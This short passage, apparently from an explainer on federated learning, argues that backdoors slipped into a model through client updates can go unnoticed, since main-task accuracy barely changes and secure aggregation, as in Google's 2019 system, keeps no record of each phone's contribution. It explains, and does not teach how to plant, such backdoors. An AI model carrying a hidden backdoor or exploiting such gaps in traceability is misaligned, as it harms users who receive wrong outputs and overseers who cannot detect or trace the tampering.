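A lack of reported incidents would be weak evidence that none had happened. A successful backdoor leaves main-task accuracy almost unchanged, and users who encounter it may take the wrong output for an ordinary mistake. An operator who found a backdoor might still be unable to trace its source. Google's 2019 system combined the updates in memory and kept no permanent record of what each phone had sent, which protected users' privacy but also removed the evidence an investigator would need.
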